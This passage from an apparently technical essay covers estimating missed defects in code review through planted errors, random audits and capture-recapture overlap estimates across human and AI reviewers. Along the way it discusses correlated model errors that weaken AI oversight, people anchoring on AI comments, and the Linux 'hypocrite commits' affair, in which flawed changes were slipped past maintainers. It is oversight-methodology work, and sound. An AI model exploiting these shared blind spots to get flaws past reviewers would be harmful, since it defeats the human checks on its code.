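The mistakes one model makes may be a poor guide to those of another. Improta and colleagues took 2,000 of the tasks that the early ChatGPT had done and gave them to gpt-oss-20B. The newer model wrote longer functions in both Python and Java. In Python, the tools reported more defects in its code but fewer functions with security problems. Differences between models can depend on the programming language. DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder had almost the same share of functions with reported defects in Python, but in Java the share was 70 percent for DeepSeek-Coder and 27 percent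 for Qwen2.5-Coder.

A team should therefore renew its planted errors when it changes models, but it may not have enough time to collect new ones. Anthropic released new models for its coding tool in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026, only two or three months apart. When a model is new, its confirmed mistakes are mostly the easy ones to find, because those may turn up within days, while a defect that appears only in rare circumstances may take a year.

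One remedy is to give the new model the tasks the old one failed. If it repeats an old mistake, the team can keep that error in the set. This doesn't reveal mistakes that only the new model makes. The team could find those by having the new model build features in a copy of the project and then testing the results far more thoroughly than usual, much as Sonwane and colleagues collected accidental bugs.

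The team could also plant old and new errors together and compare the catch rates, but it would need many of each to learn much. If reviewers catch 15 of 20 old errors (75 percent) and 12 of 20 new ones (60 percent), the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Keeping planted errors out of the product

Planted errors are riskier when software approves changes automatically. Late in the study by He and colleagues, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. A planted error in such a change could reach customers before anyone looked at it.

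The team should therefore set up its system to block marked changes from the shared code, whatever the reviewer decides, rather than rely only on a reminder to remove the error later. The mark has to be invisible to reviewers and to any AI reviewer whose comments they can read. Once the reviewer decides, the team can reveal the planted error, send the correct version through and record any real defects the reviewer found.

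If a change with a planted error stays open for days, another developer or an AI agent may copy code from it. Short deadlines reduce this risk, as does planting errors in changes that no other work depends on.

### Consent and the Linux affair

Planting errors means deceiving reviewers, who may object strongly if nobody has asked their permission. In 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, a few small changes that looked like fixes but would have introduced security flaws. The researchers wanted to show that such changes, which they called "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to a program), could get past review. They used false names and did not ask the maintainers for permission. They later said they had warned the maintainers in time to keep the flaws out of the kernel, and that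 the university's ethics board had decided the study was not research on human subjects.

Many Linux developers disagreed, because the study had used their time and tested their work without their consent. In April 2021, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, announced that he would reject contributions from the whole university. Developers then rechecked the university's earlier contributions for other flaws. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

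The affair shows that people can object to being tested even when the planted errors never reach the product. The maintainers also lost far more time than it takes to read a few small changes, because they no longer trusted the university's other work.

A company can avoid most of this by asking reviewers in advance. It can tell them that some changes over the next six months will contain planted errors, without saying which ones or how many, and that a safeguard will keep these errors out of the product. Reviewers may read more carefully than usual at first, but this effect should weaken if the period is long and the planted errors are few. The company should also promise to report only the group's catch rate. With 40 errors and 20 reviewers, each person sees about two, which is too few to judge anyone's skill.

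In an open-source project, anybody may review a change, so getting everyone's consent is hard. Researchers can instead recruit volunteers to review a copy of the project. The OpenAI contractors did similar work for pay, on code set aside for the purpose. But people who have signed up to look for bugs and spend 50 minutes on a short piece of code probably catch more than a busy maintainer would.

### Auditing a random sample

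A team can estimate missed defects without planting any. Experts review a random sample of approved changes again, running the code, writing extra tests and taking as long as they need. If they find 5 missed defects in a sample of 100 of the 880 approved changes, the estimate for all 880 is 5 × 880 / 100 = 44.

The range is wide here too. If missed defects are spread at random over the changes, finding 5 in the sample gives a 95 percent range of about 14 to 103 for the whole month. The range would be even wider if defects tended to cluster in the same changes.

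An audit doesn't require anyone to imitate real defects, but it finds only defects that the experts can recognise. In the case above, the reviewers missed 146 defects, and a sample of 100 changes would contain about 17 of them. If the experts found 10, the estimate would be 88 missed defects, which is closer to the truth than the 60 from planted errors but still much too low. Apart from chance and false reports, an audit can only underestimate the number of missed defects, while planted errors can bias the estimate in either direction.

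The second review must therefore be much more thorough than the first. McAleese and colleagues had contractors look again at ChatGPT answers that somebody had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. A second contractor working without help found serious flaws in only 6 percent of such answers. In another test, contractors examined "flawless" answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and in 24 percent of these they agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because CriticGPT had already selected the suspicious answers. Still, they suggest that a second person who reads in the same way will mostly confirm the first person's judgment, and that a different kind of review can find some of the problems the first one missed.

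Such reviews take a lot of time. The OpenAI contractors spent 50 minutes on each short piece of code. At that rate, 100 changes would take 83 hours, and a thorough audit would probably take several times as long. Preparing 40 errors to plant also takes time, but the reviews that follow are part of the normal work.

But an audit covers changes that nobody reviewed. Planting can't estimate the defects in those changes, because reviewers find neither planted errors nor real defects in code they don't read. A team could audit mainly changes that were unread or approved without comment, where missed defects are most likely, and weight the results by how common each type of change is.

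The team can also use each method to check the other. It can plant errors in the changes that it audits to learn how thorough the experts are, and it can add the real defects that they find to its next set of planted errors.

An audit can also reveal that the planted errors were too easy to find. In the case with 146 missed defects, the first reviewers would have found about 16 real defects in the 100 sampled changes, and the experts found 10 more. The reviewers caught at most 16 of 26 real defects, or 62 percent, compared with 70 percent of the planted errors. This is only weak evidence, because with so few defects the 95 percent interval for the 62 percent runs from about 43 to 78 percent, which includes 70 percent.

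## Combining human and AI reviewers in an overlap estimate

Extra readings by AI reviewers improve an overlap estimate only if each one is a separate chance to find every defect. These readings cost so little that they seem to remove the shortage of reviewers that limits such estimates. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, had ten AI models search 20 software projects for bugs. One of the cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna, searched all 20 for $15, so a team could easily pay for ten readings of its own code.

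### Repeated runs of one model

Two runs of the same model on the same code produce different lists of defects because the model generates text partly at random. The lists look like the work of two reviewers, but both depend on which defects that one model can detect.

Suppose some code contains 100 defects. In any run, the model has a 70 percent chance of finding each of 40 of them and no chance of finding the other 60. On average, each run finds 28 defects, and two runs have 19.6 in common. The estimate is 28 × 28 / 19.6 = 40, which is the number of defects the model can find. More runs narrow the interval around 40 but don't move the estimate toward 100.

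In practice, models also notice many defects only rarely. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical runs of an AI security scan on Pillow, an image library. An average run reported about 134 places in the code, and a second run added 32 new ones, so two runs shared about 102. That gives an estimated total of 134 × 134 / 102 = 176. But the ten runs together reported 243 places, 55 of them in only one run, and the first-order jackknife then gives 293. All ten runs also started from the same 30,594 matches, so a flaw anywhere else had no chance of appearing in any of them.

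Paina and colleagues took each project as it stood at the start of 2025 and compared their runs with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed across the projects over the next 18 months. An average Luna run found 7.6 percent of these bugs, or about 187. On average, 57 percent of one run's reports also appeared in another run. If that share holds for the known bugs, an overlap estimate from two runs would give a total of 187 / 0.57, or about 330 bugs, although there were at least 2,457.

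They also found that repeated runs behave like draws from a stable core of common findings and an infinite pool of rare ones. Under that model, the estimate does not converge to a fixed total, however many runs a team does.

Repeated runs are still useful for finding defects. Five runs of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 together found 26.7 percent of the known bugs, compared with 15.9 percent for an average run. A team can merge the runs into one list but should count that list as one reviewer.

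### Different models

Models from different companies seem to miss many of the same bugs. Other models found 87 percent of the known bugs that all nine Luna runs found, but only 5 percent of those that no Luna run found.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, provides the counts needed for an overlap estimate with a known total. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short pieces of work in Korean (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each of which then received five planted errors. Claude reviewed them in a new session, and so did OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

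| | GPT-5.4 found | GPT-5.4 missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude found | 35 | 21 |
| Claude missed | 29 | 65 |

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors, but there were 150. The two models together found 85, so the estimate implies that they missed 17, when they missed 65. Their overlap was 1.46 times what would be expected if their detections had been statistically independent.

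Claude's other two runs gave a worse estimate. They found 37 and 29 errors, 45 of them distinct, which gives an estimated total of 51, fewer than the 56 Claude had found in its first run alone. Song also reports that two Claude sessions shared 52 percent of their combined finds on average, compared with 37 to 46 percent for Claude and another company's model. Changing the model therefore seems to reduce the dependence between reviewers without removing it.

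An estimate 32 percent too low is not unusual. The same kind of estimate had a median error of −45 percent for pairs of NASA reviewers. The comparison is rough because the documents and defects differed, but it gives no reason to think two AI models are worse than two people. Song's counts are also uncertain. The program that matched reports to errors accepted any report with the right line number, whatever problem it described, and nobody checked its matches by hand. Song had no original output to verify Claude's reviews against.

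Larger studies of shared mistakes used multiple-choice questions instead of code. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer:

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
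| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong, which matters most for missed defects. It is more relevant to false reports. If two models tend to make the same mistake, they may both report a defect that doesn't exist, and the team may take their agreement as confirmation.

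Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared models' agreement with what chance would produce, given how accurate each model is:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 0 for independent models and 1 for complete agreement. Their version, called CAPA, also uses the probability each model gives to each possible answer. They grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

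A simpler version, which counts only whether a reviewer found or missed each defect, shows why this matters for an overlap estimate. Suppose two models each find 80 of 100 defects. If they were independent, they would both find 64 and both miss 4, so they would agree on 68. Suppose instead that they agree on 84, which is a similarity of (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. They would then both find 72 and both miss 12. The overlap estimate is 80 × 80 / 72, or about 89 defects. Since the models found 88 between them, the estimate implies that they missed only one defect rather than 12.

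If better models also make more similar mistakes, an estimate of the remaining defects based on their overlap could be close to zero when many remain. Whether current models do this when they review code is uncertain, because Goel and colleagues tested older models on questions with fixed answers.

### An earlier experiment with people

People who work separately also make some of the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested a method for making software more reliable in which several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority result is used. The expected benefit depends on the versions failing independently.

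Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They had instructions not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

All 27 versions were right on more than 99 percent of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same test about 126 times, according to a calculation from the published test statistic. This happened 1,255 times, and eight versions failed together on two tests. About half of the faults involved more than one version. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding.

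Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misstated what they did. The experiment was about writing programs, not reviewing them, but one of their suggested explanations, that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everybody, also applies to reviewers.

### A person and an AI reviewer

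Suppose a person finds 30 defects and an AI reviewer finds 40, with 24 in common. Together they found 46, and the estimated total is 30 × 40 / 24 = 50, so they seem to have missed 4. If the overlap is 1.5 times what independence would give, close to the figure for Song's two models, the true total is about 75 and they missed 29. The same lists fit many totals:

| Overlap compared with independence | Total defects | Missed by both |
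|---|---|---|
| 0.92 times | 46 | 0 |
| Equal | 50 | 4 |
| 1.2 times | 60 | 14 |
| 1.5 times | 75 | 29 |
| 2 times | 100 | 54 |

The ratio can't be below 0.92, because the code contains at least the 46 defects already found. The ratio has no such upper limit. Therefore, when the lists overlap as much as these do, the estimate can be far too low but only slightly too high.

Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for people and AI systems that review the same code separately. Several studies have compared their findings and found little overlap. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT repeated only 10 percent of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested for 179 code changes. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), which covers files of instructions for AI coding agents, three AI reviewers found between 1.3 and 3.9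 percent of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. People were much more likely to comment on something missing than the AI reviewers, which concentrated on matters such as formatting.

Paina and colleagues found a similar difference for bugs. The table shows some of the largest gaps between the bugs that maintainers fixed and those that AI models reported:

| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of AI reports |
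|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Incorrect text-search pattern | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| Supported kind of input not handled | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |

Even within the same type of bug, Luna's runs overlapped more with one another than with the maintainers' fixes, by a factor of 6.3 for the median type.

A person and an AI reviewer may therefore resemble the security and calculation specialists, whose small overlap made the estimate too high. The best result in *PROBE* shows how large such an estimate can get. GPT-5.6 Sol, in its high-effort setting, made 8,285 reports and found 20.8 percent of the maintainers' bugs. If 85 percent of its reports were real, the average for all models, the estimated total for the 20 projects is 8,285 × 0.85 / 0.208, or about 34,000 bugs. Paina and colleagues project that maintainers would fix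 only 7,200 to 9,400 bugs in these projects within ten years.

The estimate of 34,000 could be too high, because people and models look for different things, or too low, because both may overlook the same hard bugs. Maintainers mostly learn of bugs without reading the whole program, so their fixes are a poor substitute for a human reviewer's list. A small overlap shows that a person and a model find different defects, but it doesn't show how many defects they both miss.

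### When a person reads the AI's comments first

As with two human reviewers, a person who has already read the AI's comments no longer provides a separate list.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested the effect on 29 developers. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, ranging from logic errors to duplicated code and misleading documentation. The developers carried out 72 reviews, divided equally between three conditions:

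- They reviewed the program without help.
- They started from a review by ChatGPT, which on average included 42 percent of the planted problems.
- They started from a review that included every planted problem and that they believed was automatic.

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89 percent of the problems it listed. They mostly commented on the same parts of the code as ChatGPT and added few of the planted problems it had missed. In the median review, they reported 50 percent of the planted problems, the same as developers without help, and they saved no time. Reviews without help covered 484 different lines of code in total, while those that started from ChatGPT's review covered 371.

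In the example above, suppose the person reads the AI's 40 reports first, agrees with 36 and adds 4 defects of their own. The estimate is now 40 × 40 / 36, or about 44. The two lists contain 44 different defects, so the estimate suggests that almost none are left, even if the code contains 75 and both reviewers missed 31.

The experiment used short programs, and ChatGPT has improved a lot since then. But a better AI reviewer could make the problem worse, because people would have more reason to accept its comments. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 code changes in which developers acted on many automated comments but also complained that some were faulty or irrelevant.

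Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after people have submitted their own comments. This would also keep the lists separate for an overlap estimate, provided the AI reviewer doesn't see the people's comments either. The team can prevent that by giving it the code without the discussion. Starting a new session does not make a model's review independent of its earlier ones. Song found that the problems Claude identified in a new session overlapped with those it identified in the session that wrote the work about as much as the problems from two new sessions overlapped with each other.

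### False reports and different descriptions

AI reviewers can produce long lists of defects, some of them false. In the example, the AI reported 16 defects that the person did not. If 8 of these are false, only 32 of the AI's reports are real defects, and the estimate falls from 50 to 40. Unchecked false reports can therefore hide the effect of shared blind spots by raising an estimate that would otherwise be too low, but a team can't rely on the two errors to cancel out.

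The share of false reports varies greatly between studies. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, only about 40 percent of ChatGPT's additional comments were meaningful. Paina and colleagues had other AI models check a sample of reports by trying to demonstrate each bug on real input. The models confirmed 84 percent of the reports that matched no known bug. People checked 180 of the reports and agreed with the models on 93 percent of those where both reached a verdict. Treating every report that matches no known bug as false would therefore be a serious mistake.

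Running a model several times can help separate real defects from false reports, but not reliably. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a paper from a company that sells security scanners, models ran the same search five times. Of the flaws that both the company's scanner and a model found, 85 percent appeared in all five runs, compared with only 14 percent of the models' other reports. A team that kept only the reports that appeared in every run would also discard real defects that the model rarely notices, and those defects are important for estimating how many it missed.

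AI reviewers also make reports harder to match, because they may describe a problem correctly but give the wrong cause. In one test in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o identified the symptom in 98 percent of the faulty programs it correctly rejected, but the type of bug in only 59 percent. If a person reports that a function uses the wrong variable and an AI reviewer reports a missing check, they may or may not have found the same defect.

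Paina and colleagues match two reports if fixing the cause of one would also fix the other. A program first removes pairs that have little in common, and an AI model judges the rest. On 307 reports with 67 matches confirmed by experts, the model found about 98 percent of the matches and made almost no false matches. The method costs $5 to $8 per 1,000 reports, so matching doesn't have to be the expensive part of an overlap estimate.

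The team should also count the defects that an AI reviewer describes, even if it approves the code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models on code changes that looked right but were wrong. In one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong changes, although it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. An overlap estimate should count these as 16 finds.

### Measuring the dependence

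No published study appears to have tested capture-recapture with AI code reviewers against a known number of defects, although Song's counts make the calculation possible. *Mark-Evaluate* (2020) uses methods for estimating animal populations to score the quality of generated text. The closest use in review is in *Context Engineering* (2026), which applies the Lincoln-Petersen estimate after the fact to help explain why a second AI tool found defects that the first had missed. In its most extreme example, one tool finds almost no defects of a certain kind and the other finds almost all of them. But if one list is empty, there is no overlap and the formula gives no estimate. *Context Engineering* also concludes that two or three structured passes catch nearly all defects. A drop in new finds is weak evidence for this, because later passes would also find little new if they missed the same defects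 as the earlier ones.

A team could measure the dependence between its own reviewers by planting errors. Suppose it plants 40 errors, of which the person finds 20 and the AI finds 24, with 18 in common. Independent reviewers would have had 20 × 24 / 40 = 12 in common, so the actual overlap is 1.5 times the expected one. Multiplying the estimate of 50 real defects by 1.5 gives 75, of which the reviewers missed 29.

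With so few planted errors, this correction is rough. If the person and the AI had both found 16 of the planted errors instead of 18, the corrected estimate would be 21 missed defects, and if both had found 20, it would be 37. The correction also requires that both reviewers are as likely to find the same planted error as the same real defect, which is stricter than matching the average difficulty for each reviewer. Errors written by the same model that reviews the code may not meet this requirement, since the model could find them unusually easy to recognise.

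The planted errors also give an estimate that doesn't use the overlap between the real defects. Together, the person and the AI found 20 + 24 − 18 = 26 of the 40 planted errors, or 65 percent. If the 46 real defects they found are also 65 percent of the total, there are about 71, and they missed 25. That is close to the corrected overlap estimate of 29, but the agreement is only weak confirmation because both estimates depend on the same 40 planted errors.
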